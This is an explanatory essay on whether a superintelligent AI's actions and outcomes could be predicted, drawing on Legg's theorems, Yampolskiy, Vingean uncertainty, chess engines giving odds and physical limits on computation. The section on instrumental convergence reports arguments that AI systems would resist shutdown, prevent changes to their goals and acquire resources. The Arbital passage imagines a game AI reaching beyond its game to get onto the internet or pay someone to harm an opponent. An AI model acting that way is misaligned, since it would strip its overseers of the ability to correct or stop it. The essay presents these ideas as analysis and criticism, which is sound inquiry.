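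So part of Popper's argument survives. Nobody can state in advance, with adequate grounds, the content of an idea that nobody has yet had. This applies to possibilities that are easy to understand but not yet conceived, as the wheel once was, as well as to incomprehensible ones, and it gives no reason to think that any possibilities are incomprehensible.

Popper himself accepted limited social predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", such as those economists make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought long-range unconditional predictions were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions. Human society does not, and a society absorbing the inventions of a superior mind would be even further from meeting them. But conditional predictions might still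 work. If a machine finds a way to halve the price of aluminium, manufacturers will probably use more aluminium, even if none of them understand the chemistry.

The wider claim that social life is unpredictable in principle has also been challenged. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) examined three arguments for it and found that none succeeds when compared with the actual practice of social science.

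A prediction can also fail because somebody reads it. McDonough points out that Marx's published account of capitalism's internal faults allowed capitalists to study them and change their practices to avoid a revolution. Computer scientists have an exact version of this problem, in which the reader always does the opposite of what the forecaster predicts.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

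In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018) asked whether one compact method could learn to predict anything that follows a rule. Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded DeepMind, first circulated the paper in 2006. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction already described an ideal method that rapidly learns to predict every sequence a program can generate, but no program can carry it out. Legg wanted to know what a method that runs on a computer could achieve.

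Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program could write out. He defined a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits, representing the sequence so far, and always stops with a guess about the next bit. It learns to predict a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if nobody knows when that point will come. Legg also gave his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so the limits he found are not due to slow hardware.

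For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. One feeds *p* the bits so far, sees what it guesses, and writes down the opposite:

next bit = 1 − *p*(bits so far)

Take a predictor that always guesses the last bit it saw, and whose first guess, before it has seen anything, is 0.

| Step | Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
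| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The resulting sequence, 101010..., is about as simple as a sequence can be, yet this predictor gets every bit wrong. A second predictor, which always guesses the opposite of the last bit, would make at most one mistake on it. But there is also a sequence that the second predictor always gets wrong. If its first guess is also 0, that sequence is 1111..., which the first predictor learns easily.

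A combined predictor could follow whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes so far, and the first when they are tied. It learns both 101010... and 1111..., but gets every digit of 1001100110011... wrong. Each repair makes the predictor longer, and the new sequence that defeats it is a little more complicated than the old ones.

Randomising the guesses does not help much. The spoiler can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each bit and then choose the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

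Legg measured this trade-off with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a sequence, K(*ω*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out. The complexity of a predictor, K(*p*), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Both depend on the reference computer, but changing the computer alters them by at most a fixed amount.

His theorem is that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

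K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. The proof uses the spoiler. A program that writes out the spoiler for *p* needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the spoiler's complexity is at most K(*p*) + *c*. Since *p* never learns this sequence, it cannot be one of those with complexity up to *n*. Its complexity must therefore be greater than *n*, and K(*p*) + *c* must be greater than *n* as well.

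A predictor does not need to be much more complex than this either. Legg described one that stores a single number, the count of programs of length *n* or less that produce bits forever. It runs all programs of that length side by side, waits until that many have produced enough bits, and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the sequence so far. For every sequence of complexity up to *n*, its predictions are eventually all correct. The stored number takes little more than *n* bits, so the predictor has a complexity of roughly *n*.

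These sizes are small in practice. A single predictor for all sequences of complexity up to a million bits would take up about as much space as the plain text of a novella. The obstacle is finding the number it must store. No single program can compute that number for every *n*, because a short program could then build arbitrarily powerful predictors, which the theorem rules out. Legg's result shows that every predictor fails on some sequence not much more complex than itself. It does not show that human brains are too small to predict a superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anyone will ever encounter such a sequence.

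### Simple predictors of complicated things

Legg proved that one short predictor can learn sequences of any complexity, so a mind is not limited to predicting what is simpler than itself.

His example is a predictor that always guesses 0. The sequence it has to predict is the results of a million coin tosses, written as bits and followed by endless zeros. Almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can produce this sequence, because the program would have to contain the results of the tosses. The predictor makes about half a million mistakes during the tosses and none afterwards.

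Legg pointed out that more sophisticated predictors can learn subtler patterns than this dull one, such as a string that repeats. Suppose the million tosses repeat endlessly in the same order. A short program can find the shortest repeating block that fits everything so far and predict that the repetition will continue. It will have stopped making mistakes by the end of the second run-through. The sequence still has a complexity of about a million bits, but the predictor may be only a few hundred bits long, since it gets the rest of the information from the earlier tosses.

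People routinely predict events without understanding what causes them. A shopkeeper can learn when the buses pass without knowing how the timetable was made. If a far more capable agent did something regularly, people could learn to expect it in the same way, however complicated the reasons were.

Legg also proved that some sequences are hard to predict because they contain information nobody can get by observing them. For every *n*, there is a sequence of complexity roughly *n* that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn.

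Legg's unlearnable sequences are extremely slow to generate. If some program can write the *n*th bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*, then one fixed, short predictor will eventually learn to predict it. After seeing *n* bits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. An agent that acts at an ordinary pace and whose behaviour comes from a fixed program therefore does not produce one of these sequences.

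Nobody could use this predictor. After only 50 bits, it would have to run about 2 quadrillion programs for about 2 quadrillion steps each. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would take some 160,000 years to guess the next bit. Legg noted that his main results also hold for measures of complexity that count computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. So if a predictor has to finish by a deadline, anything that can run a copy of it with a little time left can act as a spoiler by doing the opposite of what it predicts.

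A superintelligence with a good model of human forecasters might be able to make their predictions wrong in this way, but it would not usually have a reason to. Surprising an opponent is useful in poker and in war, but a machine building a power station gains nothing by choosing different bolts from the ones people expected. The spoiler in Legg's proof exists only to make one predictor wrong. An agent with another aim is constrained by that aim, which gives a forecaster some basis for predicting what it will do.

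### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Legg showed that even if somebody built a very powerful predictor, they could not prove that it worked for all sequences up to a high enough level of complexity. For any consistent system of axioms that can express the claim, there is a number *m* such that, for every *n* above *m*, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Infinitely many predictors with this ability exist, so some of the unprovable statements are true. Legg put *m* at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and reference computer.

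The proof resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to describe the number in eleven. For *n* equal to one million, we can write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, and then prints that predictor.

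The search program can be short. Its axioms and search instructions might take 1,000 bits, and the number one million takes about 20 more. If the program ever found a proof, these 1,020 bits would completely describe the predictor it printed. But by the earlier theorem, a predictor that powerful has no description much shorter than a million bits. The program therefore never finds a proof, and since it checks every possible proof, no such proof exists.

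Legg concluded that developing very general prediction methods must at some point become mainly experimental. This is less alarming given that people already trust many predictors because of their records. For example, they trust experienced doctors without proof that the next diagnosis will be correct.

The result also covers only an extremely strong claim, about every sequence up to a given complexity. It does not rule out proving weaker claims, such as that the program described above learns all repeating sequences. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task to a more capable machine would also want a narrower assurance, about how the machine would behave in that task.

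### Predicting the decisions of a smarter agent

Legg's theorems are about predicting sequences of bits, and they hold whether or not an intelligent agent produced those sequences. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offered a proof about superintelligence itself. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know those goals.

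His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

It is doubtful that someone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. A beginner can predict a world chess champion's next move with complete confidence when the champion has only one legal move, and a spectator who has seen the champion play the same opening forty times can often predict the first ten moves, although neither plays like a champion. More generally, Legg's simple predictors can correctly continue sequences that they could never have produced unaided.

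The argument is much stronger if it assumes that the person can predict what the machine would do in every situation. Such a person could handle any problem by predicting what the machine would do and then doing it. In practice they would be as capable as the machine, which contradicts the definition. This version of the proof works, but it rules out only complete foresight.

The person must also make the prediction without help. Engineers who run an exact copy of a machine, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, may be able to predict what the original will do. This doesn't make them as smart as the machine, because the copy does the thinking, so there is no contradiction. To use this method, they must know the inputs in advance and have a copy that is safe to run.

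Yampolskiy's word "consistently" is also important, because a single failure is enough to make the claim true. A forecaster who correctly predicted 39 of a machine's 40 moves in a game would not have refuted him. The claim is still not trivial, because the missed move may decide the game, and then the 39 correct predictions can be of little use. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol was unusual, though many of its other moves were ordinary.

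Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. The developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which move their programs would choose on each turn, but they could predict that the programs would try to win. Writers on AI call this combination Vingean uncertainty. Yampolskiy's proof does not rule it out, because the supposition he refutes is that a person can predict the machine's decisions. A person who knows only that the machine will probably win cannot use that knowledge to play its moves, so the contradiction does not arise.

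He also suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. This cannot hold for every activity. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence would have no strategy that a careful ten-year-old couldn't find, because both can search the whole game. The gap in ability matters most in a rich domain, one too large and too little known for people to search all the good strategies or rule out surprises. Yampolskiy also reports that a program less capable overall than a person may still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

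From this he concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible, though people can still make AI safer. The impossibility does not follow from his proof. A zookeeper who cannot predict where a tiger will be at noon can still say that it will be inside its enclosure if the fence is sound. She needs to know that the fence will hold whatever the tiger does. It is difficult to know this sort of thing about a computer program, but for a different reason.

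### Checking a program and running it

One could inspect a program's code before running it to check that it will never do some forbidden thing. A theorem published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 limits such checks. It applies to any feature of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. For any such feature, no method can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

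The reason is similar to Legg's spoiler. If a perfect checker could report whether any program will ever send an email, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, sends an email if the checker reports that it never will, and otherwise sends nothing. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it reported.

But people who care about safety do not have to accept every program. They can insist on programs written so that others can check them, and reject any that the checker cannot show to be safe, though this will exclude some harmless ones. A program that adds up bills and has no network access will not send an email, and nobody needs a universal checker to see this. Rice's theorem leaves open whether anyone could build a superintelligence that people could check.

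Even when people know every rule that a system follows, they may have no shortcut for predicting what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps requires working through all million steps or doing an equally long calculation. He suggested that such processes are common in nature and explain why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

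Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this matters only to someone who wants every detail. They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random.

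The two physicists grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and gave each block a single value, throwing away the rest of the information. They then looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the block values on its own. If *f* is the original rule, *g* the new one and *P* the operation that turns cells into blocks, then for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*,

*P*(*f* ᴺᵗ(*a*)) = *g* ᵗ(*P*(*a*))

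Running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give exactly the same outcome as blurring the starting row and then running the simpler system. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simpler system that meets this condition for 240 of the 256 rules.

Their best example is rule 146, whose detailed behaviour looks random. They divided the row into blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A person can predict this by hand, because a solid black region loses one block from each end at every step of rule 128. A region 21 blocks wide disappears after 11 of these steps, or 33 steps of rule 146, whatever the surrounding cells do.

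Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, though, so it may always have had a short cut. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that any computer can. They acknowledge that their simplest coarse description of rule 110 is trivial. It relies on rule 110 never producing the pattern 01010, so one can use it to predict only that this pattern will not appear after the start.

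A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describes a somewhat better case, an automaton with 14 colours that can also perform any computation, at least when one fills in the unspecified parts of its rule in a particular way. A description with four colours correctly tracks three types of lasting structure in it and ignores everything more complicated. So some provably irreducible systems have features that people can predict with little computation, but the known examples are modest. The two physicists suspect that the 16 rules resisted coarse-graining only because the search ran out of computing power.

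They also found that each system allows some coarse descriptions and excludes others. Rule 146, for instance, cannot be predicted by tracking only whether most cells in each block are black. An all-white row stays white, but if one cell in the middle of a three-cell block is black, that block has two black cells after three steps. Every block in both starting rows is mostly white, so no rule based only on majorities could predict both results. A forecaster who gives up on details still has to find questions that have stable answers, and these may not be the questions he most wanted to ask.

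## Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting how

It is easy to predict that a world champion will beat a beginner, even when the moves are hard to predict. Vingean uncertainty, named after Vinge, means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what it will achieve. Yampolskiy's proof does not rule this out, and people are in a similar state whenever they rely on an expert. Someone who takes a taxi across an unfamiliar city doesn't know which streets the driver will use but still expects to reach the station.

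### Deep Blue and the random player

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a weak chess player has to assign a probability to each of its possible moves before it plays. When Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of every game, he gives each of them 5%. This forecast provides little information, but it is reliable, because Deep Blue will play exactly one in 20 of the moves he rates at 5%.

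Now suppose that a random player replaces Deep Blue and draws each move from the observer's own probabilities, in this case by rolling a 20-sided die. The observer's predictions for each move are the same as they were for Deep Blue, but he is confident that Deep Blue will beat almost anyone and that the random player will lose to almost anyone.

This looks like a contradiction, since the list of moves determines who wins. If P(*g*) is the probability of a complete game *g*, the probability of a win should be

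P(win) = the sum of P(*g*) over every game *g* that ends in a win

P(*g*) is the product of the probabilities of the moves in *g*. If the observer assigns both players the same move probabilities in every position, and they face the same opponent, he should give them the same chance of winning.

If a locksmith knows the three-digit code of a safe and a child does not, an observer will give every digit a 10% chance at each turn of the dial, whoever is turning it, but will expect only the locksmith to open the safe. These predictions are consistent because the observer lacks a fact that the locksmith has. In chess, no such fact is hidden from the observer. He knows the rules and can see the board, and together these determine which moves are good.

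The observer lacks only the computing power to work out every way the game could go. If each side had 20 choices at every turn, a game of 40 moves a side could go in about 10¹⁰⁴ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With unlimited computing power, he could examine them all and, if he also knew Deep Blue's program, calculate its next move instead of giving each possible move a 5% chance. Only a limited reasoner can hold those 5% estimates and still expect Deep Blue to win. The two expectations are inconsistent, but he would predict less well if he reconciled them by assuming that Deep Blue moves at random.

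The observer also reacts differently to surprises. Deep Blue plays the move it calculates to be best, so when it plays one that he thought was bad, he should usually conclude that the move is better than it looked. If the random player makes the same move, the observer learns nothing about the move and expects the game to end sooner.

### How confident the forecast can be

Elo ratings put a number on this confidence. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player whose rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

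*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A 200-point rating advantage raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 1,000-point advantage raises it to about 0.997, so the weaker player would score roughly one point in every 317 games. The rating gap doesn't help an observer predict the next move. If 20 moves are equally likely, he lacks about 4.3 bits of information about which will come next, but with a 1,000-point gap he lacks only about 0.03 bits about who will win, ignoring draws.

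The formula uses only past results, so it works without knowing how the players choose their moves. Knowing how often a player wins also reveals little about which moves they make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) examined chess programs that websites had weakened to give ordinary people a chance. A program that wins about as often as a person at a given level does not necessarily make the same moves.

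A forecast based on ratings is about average results, and a program that wins nearly all its matches can still fail badly in particular positions. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes positions in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, has trouble finding the winning move. *Chess AI* (2021) tested the same program on a puzzle with a forced checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, the program still hadn't found the mate because it had spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move.

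### What the forecast depends on

To predict a result in this way, one has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. In losing chess, the player who gets rid of all his pieces wins. A strong program playing by those rules would throw its pieces away efficiently. An observer who thought it was playing ordinary chess would confidently predict the wrong result, and his error would be greater the better the program played.

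The forecaster also needs evidence that the agent is competent. Deep Blue's past games provided this, but a superintelligence that hasn't been built has no such record. Good's ultraintelligent machine is competent by definition, so a forecast about it holds only if such a machine exists. Observers would need to see a new machine succeed at many tasks before they could tell whether it fits the definition, since they could infer little about its skill at diplomacy from its success at chess.

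Finally, competence has to decide the result. The world's best mathematician loses money at roulette as fast as anyone else who makes the same bets. Many activities lie between roulette and chess. In backgammon, the dice decide many single games, but the stronger player usually wins a long match. Wars, elections and epidemics also mix skill with luck, and nobody has a rating formula for them, so an expected score of 0.997 is a poor guide to how confident a forecaster should be about their outcomes.

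### When nobody knows the goal

People can sometimes predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal, because many goals require the same means. Explorers who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it carried electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this idea to artificial minds. He argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and prevent changes to their goals, unless their designers took steps against it. One of his examples was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games once it is switched off, so if it can plan well enough, it has a reason to resist. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence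 thesis.

A simple case shows why the thesis is plausible. Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors, one leading to a single room and the other to 10, and we think each of the 11 rooms is equally likely to be the one it wants. Then the chance that it will take the second corridor is 10 in 11. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar results for a class of simplified decision problems, showing that for most possible goals, the best policy tends to keep more options open.

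The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by working out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would be biased towards actions that preserve its desires, leave less to chance and give it more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

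The corridor example has a similar weakness, because nobody picks an AI system's goals at random from all possible goals. If its makers want the single room, the system will take the first corridor. The agent must also be able to consider the means in question. A chess program would play better on more computers, but it never tries to get them because it searches only among chess moves. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect certain tendencies in agents that consider many kinds of action and plan far ahead, but it gives little help in predicting when or how they will act on those tendencies.

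In the 1998 debate, Bostrom had suggested a more ambitious way of predicting results. He reasoned that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values and would not change its most basic ones. Those values would match its makers' values unless they had made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when somebody built the first superintelligence, and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each of them. Bostrom expected the future to settle into one of these states, and called this the track hypothesis, because events that had started down one track would continue to its end. He also predicted that, whichever track events followed, the superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

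This replaces one hard question with several others, some of which may be easier. People can study the values of engineers and governments more easily than the thoughts of a machine that does not exist. But the list of possible states is short only if the machine ends up with values that somebody holds. Bostrom granted that it could acquire other values by accident. He found a superintelligence devoted to making as many park benches as possible implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If such accidents can happen, the list could be very long.

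Bostrom also admitted that a forecaster might know which value would prevail without knowing what the world would look like. For example, someone could be certain that the future would have as much pleasure as possible but have no idea what physical structure would contain it. If several independent agents were competing, Bostrom expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, but they might reach a compromise that no one had considered. Some values also do not specify a final state. If a government wanted people to go on deciding for themselves, the forecaster would still not know what future they would choose.

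### Rich domains

A chess program can surprise people only with its moves, but an agent in the real world has many other options. Someone who badly wanted to win a chess game could bribe the opponent, drug his coffee or move a piece while he looked away. Such surprises are likely in rich domains. As an abstract game, noughts and crosses is not rich at all. Chess and go are richer because they have too many strategies for people to search, though their rules define exactly which moves are legal. Human psychology and the physical world are richer still, because people also know too little about them to say with confidence what could not happen.

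*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online AI reference work Arbital, calls an agent uncontainable if people cannot grasp all the strategies it might use. A perfect noughts and crosses program is containable because people can play perfectly too, but only if the program is limited to moves in the game. If it could use its circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, knowing the best moves would not be enough to anticipate its strategy.

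In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a computer used trial and selection to look for a circuit that would oscillate. One of the circuits it found produced the right signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers. The experimenters had not thought of this solution, even though they understood radio and the search process did not.

A harder case is a strategy that people would not recognise as good even if they saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of showing an eleventh-century person a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it. He wants a cool house and would understand why someone might run river water over a wall. But the sketch would look to him like a pointless arrangement of pipes, because he does not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive the compressor. His judgement would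 therefore not protect against bad designs, since he would reject some that work and perhaps accept some that do not.

This reader has never conceived of an air conditioner, but he could probably understand one if somebody spent long enough teaching him. He could also anticipate its main effect. If he knew that people a thousand years later wanted cool houses and were good at getting what they wanted, he could reasonably predict that their houses would be cool.

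His forecast would fail in other ways. He might wrongly say that nobody could make a closed room colder than the coldest water in the district. He would also miss the side effects, such as hot air blowing into the street, high demand for electricity on summer afternoons, and refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Nobody intended these effects, so knowing the goal would not have helped him predict them. Vingean uncertainty is most useful for predicting whether an agent will achieve its goal, but people who live with the agent may care more about the other effects of its actions.

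### How strange AlphaZero's chess was

Ted Sanders, who argued in 2023 that transformative AI was very unlikely by 2043, used chess to suggest that superhuman strategies may not be so strange. He could still predict a result without knowing the moves. He said he would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game.

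But Sanders thought the moves themselves were mostly familiar. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and it found no secret shortcut. It controlled the centre, protected its king and attacked weaknesses, as human players do, but did so better and more consistently. It also lost occasionally, by Sanders's count 24 times in 1,200 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. He expected a superintelligence to give similarly familiar advice on making paper clips, such as using good machinery and cheap metal and building large factories near their suppliers. He argued that physical law would bind a superintelligence as it binds us.

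Researchers have found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which supports his point about familiarity. But his test of comprehensibility was undemanding. A move passed if an expert could give reasons for treating it as a leading candidate, even if the expert could not say why it was better than the alternatives. Suppose an expert could always narrow AlphaZero's next move down to three sensible candidates. Over 40 moves, that would still leave about 12 quintillion possible sequences. Each move might look natural to the expert, who would still lose without having foreseen how.

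One reply to Sanders was that go looks different from chess, and that chess should not be the only comparison. Noughts and crosses allows no superhuman play, and superhuman play in chess is mostly familiar. In go, which has a much larger space of strategies, AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol astonished professionals, and human players quickly changed their moves once they had strong programs to study. If this pattern extends to science or politics, we should expect more surprises there than chess produced. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on three games, and nobody can measure how much richer politics is than go. Go professionals also learned to use many of the new moves, even though the moves had surprised them.

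The paper-clip example is less convincing than the chess one. Keeping a house cool was a familiar problem in the eleventh century, and a sensible person might have predicted thicker walls, more shade and better use of streams. Those are good solutions that people still use, but that person would have missed the most important one, air conditioning. Whether people today could miss something comparable depends on how completely they understand the relevant physics.

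### Grandmasters with an extra queen

Sanders also argued that even superhuman skill cannot make up for a large enough disadvantage. He put AlphaZero's strength at about 3,500 Elo and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, a figure he took from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on chess programs. Removing AlphaZero's queen should therefore reduce its strength to about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably beat it. The grandmaster's 1,000-point lead again gives an expected score of 0.997.

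Chess players call a handicap such as a missing knight or queen "odds", and programs used to be bad at giving them. According to *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best official result at one time control for a program playing without a knight was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches with grandmasters. An ordinary program looks for moves that work against an opponent as strong as itself. When it has no queen, nearly every move loses to such an opponent, so it has little basis for choosing the moves a human would find hardest to answer. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that more search improved the program Leela's play at odds only up to a point, after which Leela began to play like a normal program and got worse.

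Volunteers on the Leela project therefore trained networks specifically for odds games and changed how they search. The new search method alone added about 150 Elo points against people online, according to *Search-contempt*. In April 2025 Kaufman, who helps run these programs, estimated how strong a human had to be to score 50% against Leela when it played White without its queen. The last column below applies the Elo formula to a grandmaster rated 2,500.

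| Time for each player | Human rating needed to break even | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 2,850 | 0.12 |
| 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | about 2,550 | 0.43 |
| 3 minutes | about 2,450 | 0.57 |
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | about 2,350 | 0.70 |
| 10 minutes, plus 5 seconds a move | about 2,150 | 0.88 |
| Sanders's estimate | about 1,500 | 0.997 |

Kaufman based the ten-minute figure on few games. His estimates may also be too low for the current program. That December, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he announced a larger network that gained about 50 points in tests against other programs.

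Individual matches fit the table fairly well. Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five with a rating of 2,532, played four three-minute games with an extra queen in July 2025 and lost three of them. If the program had been playing at 1,500, the chance of that result would have been about one in 14 million. Ehlvest blamed his own haste, according to Kaufman's report of the match, which Restrepo quotes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, only drew a match at about a minute a game. In the same thread as Restrepo's message, Kaufman reports that the international master Levy Rozman won 3–2 with five minutes a game plus three seconds a move.

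With smaller handicaps, the program beats nearly everyone at these speeds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight, with a prize for scoring more than half the points. Several grandmasters failed to win it, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2,700, succeeded, by 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that when Leela gave up a rook instead, it won 39 blitz games against players in the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost nine.

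These numbers probably overstate the program's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who are losing keep trying. People may also copy Leela's quick pace and play worse than usual. Neither effect explains why grandmasters lost matches for a prize, but the second may well have affected Ehlvest.

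Extra time helps people a great deal. In the Jerusalem event, strong players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela played 31 games without a rook, moving at blitz speed, and won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its performance rating was 2,321, roughly 600 points below its level in blitz with the same handicap. It may have done slightly worse than it could, because its settings assumed opponents strong enough to score half the points, so it often allowed weaker players an early draw. In each of its five losses, the human scored at least 97% on the website's measure of accuracy. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a rook handicap makes an even match for a player rated about 2,400, and a knight handicap for one rated about 2,600.

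Sanders was therefore probably right that a grandmaster with an extra queen would almost certainly win a slow match. He may also have been right about AlphaZero itself, which nobody had trained to play without a queen. But he drew a lesson about superhuman ability in general, and the specially trained programs are a better test of that. In games of three to ten minutes, they were 650 to 950 points stronger than he estimated, enough that a grandmaster would no longer be nearly certain to win.

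His method wrongly assumed that each missing pawn lowers a player's strength by a fixed number of rating points, regardless of the opponent or time limit. A queen is decisive if the player who has it can safely simplify the position. Leela avoids exchanges and keeps the board complicated until the human errs, so the queen's value depends partly on how often people make mistakes under pressure. Chess experts also failed to foresee how large a handicap an engine could give. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that a decade earlier people would have taken the idea of giving grandmasters queen odds as a joke, and he concluded that chess was more complicated than they had thought.

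The developers knew their goal and could play as many practice games as they liked against programs that imitate human players. Kaufman noted that data on which tricks work on people in ordinary life is much harder to collect, though he expected this to become a problem eventually.

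## Using physical law to bound future technology

Chess has fixed rules that bind every player, human or machine. Outside games, the nearest equivalent is physical law, which applies to an invention no matter who designs it. Forecasters can use it to set upper and lower limits on what future technology could do. The upper limit comes from what known law rules out, since no technology will ever do those things. If someone can show that a particular design would work under known law, technology could one day do at least that much, which sets the lower limit. Later engineers may improve on the design or decide not to build it.

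One workable design is enough to establish a lower limit on what future technology can do. An upper limit has to follow from a physical law that applies to every possible design, because even a thorough survey of known designs would leave out those nobody has thought of.

### The least energy that erases a bit

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), worked out an upper limit for computers. He pictured a bit as a particle that can rest in either of two hollows, the left one standing for 0 and the right one for 1. To erase the bit is to leave the particle in the right-hand hollow wherever it started. Someone who knows where the particle is can push it over the hump, catch it on the way down and recover all the energy. But a computer applies the same push to every bit, whatever the bit contains. Without friction, the laws of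 mechanics work equally well backwards. A push that brought both starting positions to the same end would, in reverse, send one starting position to two different ends, which is impossible. So some energy has to escape as heat, and the minimum is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

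A current processor uses far more. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at a peak of 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or 4 quadrillion 16-bit ones. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the chip's power at roughly 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The table assumes 2 kilowatts and takes the energy of a single switch from *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021).

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
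|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One switch in an ordinary silicon chip | about 10⁻¹⁷ | about 3,500 |
| One 4-bit operation on a Rubin | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 14 million |
| One 16-bit operation on a Rubin | about 5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 170 million |

The last two rows exaggerate the room for improvement because one operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that an efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If each switch erased one bit using the minimum energy, a chip could be about 5,000 to 500,000 times as efficient as the Rubin.

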